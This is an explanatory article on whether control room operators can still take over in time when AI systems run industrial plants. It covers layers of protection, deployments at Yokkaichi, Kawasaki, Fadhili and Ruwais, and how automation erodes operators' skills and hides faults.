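# Can operators intervene in time when AI controls an industrial process?

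## What does a control room operator do, and what protects the plant if control fails?

Process control means keeping a plant's temperatures, pressures, levels and flows where they should be by adjusting valves, pumps and heaters. In a refinery, a chemical works or a power station, automatic controllers make most of these adjustments. A small crew in a control room watches the controllers, changes their targets and steps in when something goes wrong. Some plants now give part of this work to an AI controller, a system trained on data or in simulation that changes the targets or moves the valves itself. Whether operators can still step in when an AI controller goes wrong depends on what they do during normal operation and on what other safeguards keep a fault from becoming an accident.

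### The control loop

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the base in a heat exchanger called a reboiler. Lighter components rise as vapour and leave at the top, where cooling water condenses them, and heavier liquid leaves at the base as "bottom product". According to the University of Waterloo's *Bottom Product Transcript*, part of an online course for chemical engineers, the reboiler must not flood or dry out, and the liquid should cover the heating tubes because exposed tubes get hotter and become a hazard.

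A feedback loop holds the liquid level without operator action. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with the set point (the desired level). The controller then opens or closes the valve on the bottom product line to shrink the difference. If the level is too high, the valve opens further and more liquid leaves.

An exercise in the University of Waterloo's *Piping and Instrumentation Diagram (P&ID)* describes a malfunction in the loop. A small column takes in 120 litres of feed an hour, of which 80 should leave at the base and 40 at the top. The meter on the bottom line reads 86, so the reboiler is losing about 6 litres an hour. The suggested causes are the controller's settings or an unstable level sensor. A sensor fault is the worse possibility, because if the sensor reads too high, the controller will drain the reboiler while the screen shows a normal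 level.

A second loop on the same column controls the heat. Composition is hard to measure continuously, so lecture notes from the University at Buffalo use temperature as a stand-in, measured at a tray (one of the plates inside the column) where it responds strongly to changes in composition. Li, of Hualu Engineering & Technology in Xi'an, describes a common way to control that temperature. The temperature controller changes the set point of a second controller, which measures steam flow and moves the steam valve. This "cascade" compensates for swings in steam pressure and shortens the lag in the temperature's response. It also provides two places to intervene, the set point and the valve, which leave a person with quite different work to do.

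### What operators do all day

A control room operator mostly manages set points. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, describes the operator as controlling the outer loop, for example by choosing the temperature a furnace should reach. Automation runs the inner loop, supplying the energy to reach that temperature. When the plant is running steadily, the control room is nearly silent. The operator watches three or four screens, adjusts a value now and then, tests standby equipment, keeps the log and briefs the next shift.

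A typical refinery shift has a shift leader, one operator at the console and two to five field operators in the plant. The field operators take samples, prepare equipment and check whether the instruments are accurate. A console operator who doubts the displayed reboiler level can phone one of them for a reading from the gauge on the vessel itself.

Start-up is harder. In a plant that runs continuously, it happens rarely and can take many hours or even days. The crew has written procedures, but must also use skills they may not have used since the last shutdown, and get them right the first time. Nazir, Colombo and Manca point out in *The role of Situation Awareness for the Operators of Process Industry* (2012) that one console operator and one field operator cannot manage some start-ups and shutdowns alone. There is too much to do, and some steps physically require several people at once.

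During an upset, the operator has to notice the disturbance, find its cause and choose a remedy while the fault spreads. The plant may take seconds or minutes to show any response to each action. Kluge cites an estimate that a severe failure in a nuclear plant could change the state of 500 warning indicators in the first minute and more than 800 within two minutes. Some upsets have a written procedure, but in others the crew must work out what is happening before it can tell which procedure applies, if any does. Shutting down is usually the safe choice, but the company loses money from halted production and has to start the plant up again.

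Human factors researchers call the operator's grasp of all this situation awareness. The usual account is Mica Endsley's model of 1995, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Nazir and colleagues apply it to process plants, and it fits the draining reboiler well:

- **Perception** is seeing that the bottom flow reads 86 and that the level is falling.
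- **Comprehension** is realising that more liquid is leaving than arriving, and that the level sensor itself may be at fault.
- **Projection** is working out that if 12 litres of liquid cover the tubes, they will be bare in two hours.

An operator can read every value correctly and still misidentify the faulty part, or identify the right part and misjudge how much time is left. Field operators perceive things that their colleagues at the console do not, such as noise and radiant heat. Nazir and colleagues add that good awareness in each person does not guarantee good awareness in the team.

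### What happens when the cooling water stops

Suppose the pump that supplies the column's cooling water fails. Vapour at the top stops condensing while steam keeps boiling the liquid at the base, so the pressure rises. Several safeguards can now respond. Engineers call a safeguard a layer of protection if it can stop the accident independently of the others. The order below follows a scheme that Kluge takes from an industry group, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium.

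| Layer | What happens at the column | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | The controllers cut back the steam | Automatic controller |
| Alarm and operator response | A high-pressure alarm sounds; the operator shuts off the steam and starts the standby pump | Operator, with field staff |
| Safety instrumented system | A separate pressure sensor triggers separate logic, which closes a separate steam valve | Automatic trip |
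| Relief and containment | A relief valve opens and lets vapour out; a bund (a low wall) holds any spilled liquid | The pressure itself, and the structure |
| Emergency response | Evacuation, fire fighting, first aid | Site crews, then public services |

"Alarm" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, explains that the American and international standards define an alarm as a sound or visible signal to the operator that indicates a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition and requires a timely response. A message to a maintenance engineer is therefore not an alarm, and neither is a notice that a pump has stopped when it was supposed to. The IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the international standard, covers alarms from both ordinary control and the safety instrumented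 system, and divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wants every alarm to have a defined response and to sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. How early that is depends on the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if no protection acts.

HSE also puts numbers on the layers, in undated guidance that leans on standards from the 1990s. A site may not claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. That is about one every 11 years. For the operator, HSE uses a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. The typical figure is one in ten in a well-designed system, and one in a hundred is the best a site can hope for after exceptional care over alarms, instructions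 and training. Put the typical figures together for the column:

10⁻⁵ failures per hour × 8,760 hours per year × 0.1 ≈ 0.009 per year

About once every 114 years, then, the operator fails to stop a dangerous control failure and the safety instrumented system has to act.

This multiplication is valid only if the two layers fail independently. If the controller and the alarm share a pressure sensor and the sensor sticks, the controller does nothing, the alarm stays silent, and the operator has no alarm to respond to. HSE therefore asks for protective systems to be sufficiently independent of ordinary control, down to separate cables and, where necessary, different technology. It also counts a control system failure as part of what starts an accident, and gives the control system no credit as a safeguard. An AI controller that does the job of ordinary control should be treated the same way.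 If it is very good, the other layers will be needed less often, but it still won't count as one of them.

### Where AI can sit

An **advising** AI supports the operator's decisions in the second layer. Neve, in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, an article for chemical engineers, calls it a "sidecar". When a cooling water pump fails, for example, the AI suggests what to do and in what order, but does not touch the safety system. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, adds that AI can filter alarms and propose diagnoses. The operator can reject any of this advice, because nothing reaches the plant until a person acts, but that protects the plant only if the person checks the advice. In a case Neve describes, an AI recommended replacing a temperature sensor when the real fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the fault still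 there, and the furnace caught fire.

When the AI changes set points, it does the outer-loop work that Kluge describes as the operator's own. It might raise the tray temperature by a degree to get a purer product, while the ordinary temperature and steam flow controllers keep running underneath. In a sensibly designed installation, the operator can refuse the new value, enter another or switch the AI off. The column keeps running on conventional control, so falling back causes fairly little disruption. The drawback is that the operator no longer makes the small, frequent decisions that used to be most of the job.

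**Moving valves.** Here the AI replaces the controller inside the loop. Bye describes a machine-learning agent in the chemical industry that controls the level in a tank. Its developers tried it because a conventional controller could not do the job, and once trained, it worked perfectly. An operator can switch such a loop to manual and position the valve from the console. But if no conventional controller could hold the level, the operator has no other automatic control to fall back on and can only keep adjusting the valve manually or shut down.

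Neve would not allow this third role at all. He argues that AI gives likely answers, while control loops and safety shutdowns need answers that are certain. This objection looks too broad for control loops. Bye notes that machine-learning algorithms, unlike large language models, can to a certain extent be shown to give the same output for the same input, so engineers can test them much like other software. He would limit the algorithm to a few known inputs and outputs, test it for that use, and rely on a separate safety system in case it fails. But the tests may not include every condition the plant will meet, and an algorithm that always gives the same output for the same input can still be wrong in a condition nobody tested. Bye and Neve are closer on safety instrumented systems, which Bye thinks are not ready for AI and Neve wants left as they are. The old HSE guidance does not rule out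 a learning system for direct process control, but it calls such a use "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

Bye also describes an AI that bypasses the control room and runs the plant by itself, with operators able to interrupt it. He can imagine this for a reactor on the moon, but he expects normal industrial plants to still need some human oversight.

### "A human can take over" is a safety claim

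AI controllers usually come with the assurance that an operator can always take over. This is a claim that a safeguard will work, and HSE treats it as one. Where a safety function needs the operator to act, HSE counts the operator as part of the safety system, with a probability of failure like any valve. If a site wants to claim better than one failure in ten, the alarm and the operator together must meet a formal reliability standard. Under the industry guidance that HSE cites, the alarm should then be independent of the control system, the written response should be simple and never vary, and the site should state and verify the operator's workload and performance.

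HSE lists mistakes that companies make about people in their risk assessments, such as treating operators as "superhuman" and assuming that someone will always be present, detect the problem and act at once. Some companies also give a precise and very small probability of human error without documenting where it came from.

If an AI controlling the column's steam valve began to let in too much steam, an operator would have to take over before the relief valve opened. The operator would have to be at the console, notice the pressure rising, and realise that the controller was the cause, even though a cooling water failure would look much the same at first. They would also need to know how to put the valve into manual, and to have controlled the column that way recently enough to do it well.

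The argument that operators will intervene in time belongs in the plant's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. A safety case runs from the start of development until the plant closes, so an argument about operators who adjusted set points every day needs to be reviewed once an AI adjusts them instead.

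Bye asks whether we can still assume that people can intervene after a long period of only monitoring. The calculation for the column assumes they can. If operators miss the alarm one time in two after months of watching an AI, instead of one time in ten, the safety instrumented system has to act about every 23 years instead of every 114.

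## Where does AI already control industrial plant, and what is left to the operator?

The jump from one missed alarm in ten to one in two is an assumption, and the obvious place to check it is in plants that already run under AI control, but there are few of them. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) summarises a roundtable held in October 2024 by its publisher, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). Participants said that AI was widely used to design and monitor plants but much less often to control them, although they saw a clear drive towards control. Almost all public information about plants that AI does control comes from the companies that sell or use the systems, and they report energy savings in far more detail than anything about their operators.

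### Yokkaichi: two valves, every 15 minutes

The best documented case is a purification tower at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The tower separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Two valves have to keep the liquid level steady while the tower uses as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. A sudden change in the weather can upset the balance. Neither ordinary feedback control nor more advanced model-based control could cope with this, so operators set the valves themselves. They made an adjustment about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa.

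Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, gave this job to a reinforcement learning controller. Such a program tries out actions, here in a simulator, and gets a numerical score for the results. Over many trials, it adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the score. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of this score "the key" in Yokogawa (2023), and recommends building knowledge of process control into it. If the engineers leave a hazard out of the score, the training gives the controller no incentive to avoid it, so some other limit has to keep the plant away from that hazard.

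The two companies moved towards direct control in steps. They trained the controller on a simulated copy of the plant, then checked it against past operating data, including data from periods when there had been problems (Yokogawa, 2022). They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months the AI only advised. Operators reviewed each valve setting it proposed and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs the plant. The AI started moving the valves itself only after those six months.

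The AI at ENEOS Materials controls the plant within rule-based limits. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and the interlocks automatically block an action when conditions are unsafe for it. Operators can also stop the AI. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at the company, told Control Global that the AI "was never the only safety barrier". The published accounts do not include the rules, such as how far or how fast the AI may move a valve, or what happens when it reaches a limit.

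The companies report that in its first long test, in January and February 2022, the controller ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, they say, it coped with swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and used about 40% less steam than manual control. By September 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

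The four-year record may cover more than one version of the controller. The 2023 announcement presents it as a strength that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a set of interviews with the Yokkaichi team, describes a new version that went into use in April 2022, also after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Anyone using the four years as safety evidence would need to know how many versions they cover, because a good record for one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next.

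The operators' job at the tower is now to watch. According to the interviews, several operators phoned a member of the production team during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, which was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Sakura reports no manual takeover in that period, so the AI apparently kept running after the calls. The operators could stop it at any time, but some wanted permission first, and in an emergency the call would use up part of the time they had to intervene. The team says that operators now feel comfortable with the AI, and puts its reliability at 100%.

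The team also says that operators can always switch the AI off and return to "normal DCS operation". For these two valves, though, normal operation required a person to make an adjustment every 15 minutes, because the DCS could not do the job alone. At that rate, four years of AI control have replaced about 140,000 manual adjustments. Neither company reports how many of today's operators have ever controlled the level manually, or whether they still practise. Taking over from the AI may also be harder than the old manual job. The team says the AI can operate both valves at once and a person cannot, so an operator who stops it may have to start from a combination of settings that no operator would have chosen.

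There is also no report of how long an operator would need to steady the tower after taking over. The 35-day test could not have measured this because no takeover occurred.

### Larger units at Kawasaki and Fadhili

ENEOS Corporation, an oil refiner in the same group, developed a separate system for its Kawasaki refinery with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. The system began with a unit that extracts butadiene (Preferred Networks, 2023). ENEOS (2024) announced that AI was also running an atmospheric distillation unit, the first big column in a refinery, which splits crude oil into its main products.

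Yokogawa's algorithm is also used in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. They run the unit that washes natural gas with an amine solvent to remove acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide.

| | Kawasaki, butadiene | Kawasaki, crude oil | Fadhili, acid gas removal |
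|---|---|---|---|
| **Running since** | January 2023 | January 2024 | Announced October 2025, with evaluation still under way |
| **What the AI measures** | 363 sensors, to control 13 key factors such as temperature and pressure | 930 sensors, to control 24 key factors | Not stated |
| **What it moves** | 9 valves at once | 13 valves at once | Not stated |
| **Limits on it** | Not stated | Not stated | The plant's existing safety functions |
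| **Who can switch it off** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| **Results the companies report** | More economical and efficient than manual operation | More stable and efficient than manual operation | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, far less manual intervention |

The crude unit is the hardest of the three for a person to take over. The AI keeps it steady even while the refinery switches from one crude oil to another, which ENEOS says used to take years of experience. The company has fewer experienced operators than it once had, and says in *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that it wants plant operation to be "independent of human skills". That is a sensible response to a staff shortage, but the people who could have run the unit without the AI are retiring. If the AI stopped during a crude switch, an operator could hardly manage 13 valves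 by hand, so conventional controllers would have to hold most of them, and ENEOS does not report whether they would.

In 2024 ENEOS planned to extend AI control to its other refineries. ENEOS (2026) mentions a wider programme, at nine refineries by the 2026 fiscal year, that uses AI for maintenance rather than control.

At Fadhili, engineers trained the controllers in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Yokogawa lists a drop in manual intervention among the benefits, but doesn't quantify it or describe the interventions that remain. It would be good news if operators now make only a few routine corrections a week, but if the few remaining interventions are difficult ones, operators are left with only the hardest part of their old job.

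### Ruwais: an AI that deals with upsets

The AI at Yokkaichi, Kawasaki and Fadhili handles ordinary control. A trial at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, went further and gave AI part of the operator's layer of protection, the response to upsets. Ford (2026) writes in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* that an AI agent there identified and corrected abnormal situations by itself, "with minimal operator oversight". Ford was writing for Honeywell, which supplied the system.

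The trials took place in 2025 on a plant in production. In *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge says the technology could raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and cut operating costs by up to 15%, but these figures are not measured results. The two companies' announcements do not identify the unit, the variables the AI could change or the limits on it. They also do not include how many abnormal situations occurred or how often an operator disagreed with the AI.

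Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) describes three kinds of agent in Experion Cognition, the product Honeywell demonstrated at Ruwais. The first looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted but still give a plausible value and so trigger no alarm. It can replace the bad reading with a calculated one. In the column from the previous section, that might stop a stuck level sensor from draining the reboiler. But if the agent wrongly classed a healthy sensor as faulty, the controller would start following a wrong value. The second agent uses machine learning on past data to find unusual patterns across the process, and the third applies fixed rules. The plant's experts approve every response in advance, and the AI does not create new ones while the plant is running, so the operator must still handle any upset that nobody prepared for.

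Honeywell's descriptions of the operator's role are hard to reconcile. Graeme Laycock, one of its directors, says in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* that users can pause the system, review its planned actions and allow them or not, so "the operator is still in control". Ford's "minimal operator oversight" sounds like a different arrangement. Whether the operator can intervene in time depends largely on what the agent does when the operator does nothing. If it waits for approval, a distracted operator delays the response. If it goes ahead unless someone pauses it, the operator has to notice the action, judge it and object before it takes effect. Honeywell describes both approved changes and fully automatic ones, and its accounts of the Ruwais trial do not make clear which were used.

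The operator may also have less experience and more to watch. In a release carried by Hydrocarbon Processing, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), Honeywell promises to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run plants as a veteran would. Yet Colin Hams, who manages the product, told a users' conference that people can actively monitor only three to five things during a start-up or an upset. He meant this as a reason to automate, but the limit applies just as much to an operator who has to check what the agents are doing or take over from them.

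### AI that only advises

In November 2026, the German chemical company Evonik described an advisory system in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained models that reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. A dashboard shows operators the most efficient way to run the plant at that moment, and they decide whether to follow it. The first applications cut steam use per unit of product by about 6%. This is far less than the 40% reported at Yokkaichi, but little can be concluded about the value of direct control because the plants and starting points are so different.

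Other systems are meant to give the operator more time. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, according to Ford, Honeywell's assistant predicted alarms up to 10 minutes before they happened. chemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* reports an average of 5 to 10 minutes across several pilots. That extra time could help a great deal in an upset, but neither account gives the number of false predictions or missed alarms, and an operator who has seen many false predictions may well ignore the next one. The assistant also shows what operators did in similar past events and, according to Control Global's *AI assistant accelerates operator expertise*, lets the operator start one of those actions with a single click, so the operator still formally makes the decision but can do so with very little thought.

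Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Sequence Assistant Agent* describes a power-station assistant that follows a start-up step by step, finds what is blocking a stalled step and recommends what to do next. It would help with a task that crews seldom get to practise, but the product sheet doesn't name any station that uses it.

### How common is AI control?

Britain's HSE collected 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors for *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). An anonymous online survey, which ran from August to November 2024 and reached people mainly through LinkedIn, supplied 150 of them. HSE staff added the other 97 from their own knowledge and contacts. A language-processing program sorted the descriptions into categories and was right about 84% of the time on a sample of 100.

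It put 21.0% of the uses, or about 52, under "control of plant/equipment". That is an upper limit for process control among the uses it could sort, because the category also includes driverless vehicles, robots and drones, and the sectors most over-represented in it were construction, logistics and manufacturing. Another 82 uses fitted no category. In one of the process examples, an AI sets the limits on fill levels as conditions change, whereas at Yokkaichi fixed rules limit the AI.

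Respondents worried that people would rely too much on AI, and so become less vigilant and lose safety-critical skills. They also mentioned operators who stop responding to warnings because there are too many, and AI that behaves unpredictably in conditions outside its training. The study collected opinions about what might happen and did not measure whether any of these problems had occurred. Respondents listed human approval of high-risk decisions, separate safety systems without AI, and automatic shutdown or fallback as safeguards. Chambers and colleagues think more critical and autonomous uses will need assurance beyond "simple human oversight".

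The survey cannot show how many plants use AI control. People chose whether to take part, and those with an AI project to talk about were probably more willing. They described their own systems, and some did not know what kind of AI they had. The researchers call the result indicative and warn that parts may already be out of date.

The engineers at IChemE's roundtable suggested examining an AI controller before it goes live by including its developer in a HAZOP, a structured team review of how a process could depart from its design and what would follow. They doubted that developers could give that much time to every project. They also speculated that the strongest business case for AI in process control might be that a plant could employ fewer people. A plant that did so would have fewer operators available to take over.

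## How does handing over control weaken an operator's grasp of the plant?

Even the operators who stay may become less able to take over, because they lose practice that helped teach them to run the plant. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about the process industries in *Ironies of Automation*, which is still the best place to start.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

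Once control is handed over, the operator's job is to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill in adjusting the plant, knowledge of how it behaves and an up-to-date picture of its state. People build and keep all three by controlling the plant, which the operator no longer does. If the automation cannot cope, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator has to take over with reduced skill when the task demands more than usual.

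Bainbridge warns that experts will also lose their skills if they never control the plant, so an operator who only monitors it may not be able to rely on calling one. She calls monitoring itself "an impossible task." The company installed the controller because it does the job better than a person, weighing more variables by more exact criteria, so nobody can check its decisions as fast as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it may not be good enough for that either.

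Automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling the plant could do well. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

"Impossible" is too strong in one respect, because an operator can see that a reactor is overheating without checking the controller's decisions. But watching the plant isn't enough, because a developing fault often doesn't show up in the temperatures and pressures that operators watch, as the reactor example below shows.

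### From controlling to watching

After a period of watching automation instead of controlling the plant, an operator is "out of the loop" and slower or less able to take over. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes the control loop, where a person acts on the plant, from the information loop, where a person knows what is going on. It interprets Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on out-of-the-loop performance as mainly about information. An operator could in principle give up control and stay fully informed, but operators used to get much of their information by controlling the plant.

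Operators tend to look at the plant less once they hand over control. Someone who sets a valve every 15 minutes has to look at the level each time. Without that task, the operator has to look purely to monitor. Bainbridge notes that manual operators spot odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, though they may be as poor as anyone else at spotting changes in other variables. She cites vigilance studies published by Mackworth in 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, a small fraction of a twelve-hour shift. Making operators keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The result is a loss of perception, the first level of situation awareness. Alarms partly compensate, but somebody then has to notice when an alarm has stopped working.

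**Losing feedback from one's own actions** weakens comprehension and projection, the second and third levels. An operator who opens a cooling valve by five points expects the temperature to fall by a certain amount after a certain delay. If it falls by less, something has changed. Each adjustment tests the operator's understanding, and a manual operator makes dozens in a shift. When an AI moves the valve, the same numbers appear on the screen, but the operator has made no prediction to compare them with.

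According to Bainbridge, operators mostly carry in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they have made about the process, and very little raw data. This knowledge takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must suddenly take over from an AI has no such period and has to act on very little information. Honeywell reports that its alarm predictions give 10 minutes' warning at best, which is shorter than the shortest of these visits. But operators who arrived early were in no hurry, and nobody had measured how quickly they could have got ready.

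Even well-founded trust in the automation can weaken an operator's grasp of the plant. The 35-day test at Yokkaichi replaced about 3,360 manual adjustments without a reported takeover. An operator who had checked the AI that often would have gained very little. It makes sense to focus on other things, but the same habit will let a bad adjustment through when one comes. Slides from a 2021 event at the US National Academies describe two ways this damages perception: complacency, in which people stop monitoring the process and miss the failure, and automation bias, in which they do what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind it.

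Bye uses the term "miscalibrated trust" for people who trust a system that gives wrong answers, or distrust one that is right. Correcting this would not solve the problem here, because a controller that goes wrong once in four years deserves a great deal of trust, and a person who trusts it that much will hardly ever check it. To keep people alert, Bye suggests what he calls a "wild idea", having a language model mix good and bad advice at random. Bainbridge had already warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She also cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help. They still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

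Bainbridge says that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the fine sense of how far to move a control and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner.

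Poor control then makes it harder to understand the plant. If the temperature starts to swing after a takeover, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last valve movement was too big. Correcting the swings also adds work. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace that knowledge. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. ENEOS is now in that position at Kawasaki, as its experienced people retire.

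Bye shares this concern about people who have only ever monitored the process, but has no data on it. Plants may already hold some. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) that control systems log operators' manual interventions, but companies rarely analyse the logs. A site could use them to find out when each operator last ran a given loop manually. Some operators seem to have noticed their own grasp of the plant weakening. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

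**Mode confusion** is a failure to comprehend what the automation is doing. An operator may believe that a controller is in automatic when a colleague has left it in manual, or that the AI is still moving a valve when it has handed the valve back to the ordinary control system. According to the National Academies slides, when automation fails, people who do not understand what it is doing intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026), a paper on nuclear operators, lists late diagnosis, use of the wrong procedure and poor crew coordination as effects of weakened situation awareness in general.

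### How a good controller hides a fault

Bainbridge warns that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, an effect engineers also call masking. The controller counteracts the change in a variable, so no trend appears until the failure is beyond control.

Suppose a chemical reaction gives off heat, and cooling water flowing around the reactor carries it away. A controller holds the reactor at 80 °C by adjusting the cooling water valve, which is normally 40% open. Deposits begin to build up on the cooling surface (fouling), so the same amount of water removes less heat. To compensate, the controller opens the valve by one more percentage point each hour, and after 60 hours the valve is fully open.

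| Hours since fouling began | Reactor temperature | Valve opening | Hours until the valve is fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | 40% | 60 |
| 10 | 80 °C | 50% | 50 |
| 40 | 80 °C | 80% | 20 |
| 59 | 80 °C | 99% | 1 |
| 60 | 80 °C | 100% | 0 |
| Over 60 | Rising | 100% | None |

For 60 hours the temperature display looks normal. By then the cooling valve is fully open, and as the fouling continues, the temperature starts to climb. In many reactions of this kind, a higher temperature also speeds up the reaction, which gives off more heat. A high-temperature alarm set at 85 °C sounds only after the cooling has reached its limit. Switching the valve to manual can't increase the cooling at that point, so the operator has to cut the feed or shut the reactor down.

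A graph of the valve opening over several days would have revealed the fault. It shows a straight rising line, which anyone can extend to 100% to find the deadline. The current opening alone is much less useful, because an operator can't interpret a reading of 70% without remembering that a clean reactor needs 40%. A graph of one shift is not much better, because the 60-hour rise spans five shifts and each twelve-hour crew sees the valve move by 12 points at most. An alarm set at 80% would sound with 20 hours to spare. Bainbridge recommends something similar when she says that the automation should also watch for unusual movement in the variables.

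Operators controlling the reactor manually would not have needed the graph, because between them they would have opened the valve by 60 points. Somebody would probably have asked why the reactor needed so much more cooling than on Monday.

Real fouling is seldom this regular, and a valve's effect is rarely proportional to its opening, so the true deadline could come sooner or later than the line suggests. But the better the controller holds the temperature, the less operators can tell from it about the cooling, even when every instrument works and the controller makes no mistake. Missing and failed instruments can also hide a fault, but in a different way.

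### What AI adds

The problems described so far arise with any automation, and even a simple feedback controller can hide the fouling. AI makes some of these problems worse and adds others.

One difference is that an AI can adjust many things together. It might respond to the fouling by opening the cooling valve, cooling the feed and slowing it down. Suppose the three adjustments are equally effective and have equal room to move. Each then changes a third as fast as the valve did alone, and the temperature looks normal for 180 hours instead of 60. That gives people five more days to find the fouling and arrange to clean the reactor. But none of the three trends stands out much, and all three adjustments reach their limits at the same time, leaving none for the operator who takes over. Conventional controllers that coordinate several variables can do the same, so the difference is one of degree,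 but the AI at Kawasaki moves 13 valves at once.

An operator may also be unable to work out why an AI did something. Bainbridge argues that if people are to check a computer's decisions, the computer must decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace its steps to find where the disagreement starts. A trained network usually has no such steps to trace. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned about stopping the AI could not tell from its valve movements alone whether it had found a better method or made a mistake.

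Bye uses Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between showing users the inner workings of automation and showing them its function. He expects AI to reveal little of its inner workings, but thinks it might be able to give the reasons for its conclusions. According to a report by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, and operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge. They would have to do this while also diagnosing the plant.

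Operators' knowledge of an AI can go out of date. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a hazard analysis of AI systems, lists online learning and model updates as causes of change in an AI's behaviour. When engineers retune an ordinary controller, they can tell the crew which setting they changed, but retraining a model can alter how it responds in conditions that nobody meant to affect. At Yokkaichi, what operators learned from watching the 35-day test may not have applied to the version that followed it. If a model learns continuously while it runs, its behaviour can change with no specific update to brief operators about.

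Unlike a valve controller, a language model can give a fluent but wrong explanation of what the plant is doing. Bye notes that these models can hallucinate, producing false statements that look just like true ones. He adds that 94% accuracy may be enough for some uses, but that nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Suppose an assistant wrongly attributes the reactor's rising temperature to a faulty sensor. An operator who has seen the valve creep open for two days will not believe it. An operator who has been out of the loop cannot check the explanation, and may send for an instrument technician when the reactor needs its feed cut. Without the assistant, that operator would at least have known that the cause was unknown. A more accurate model will make fewer of these mistakes, but people will also check it less often.

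### The case for handing over

Automation can also improve an operator's grasp of the plant by taking over work that gets in the way of thinking. Bainbridge reports some of the evidence, from two 1981 studies. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single loop better manually, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned in more depth during aircraft emergencies, and suggested that it freed them to think about other things. The pilots planned in less depth in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. So people may use the freed attention to plan for problems they regard as their own, and think less about those they have handed over.

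Bainbridge cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues, which found that operators had less stress, lower workload and better health when the process was easy to control, whether manually or by adequate automation. The study showed only correlations, but stress leads to errors, so an operator worn out by a process that is hard to control is a poor safeguard.

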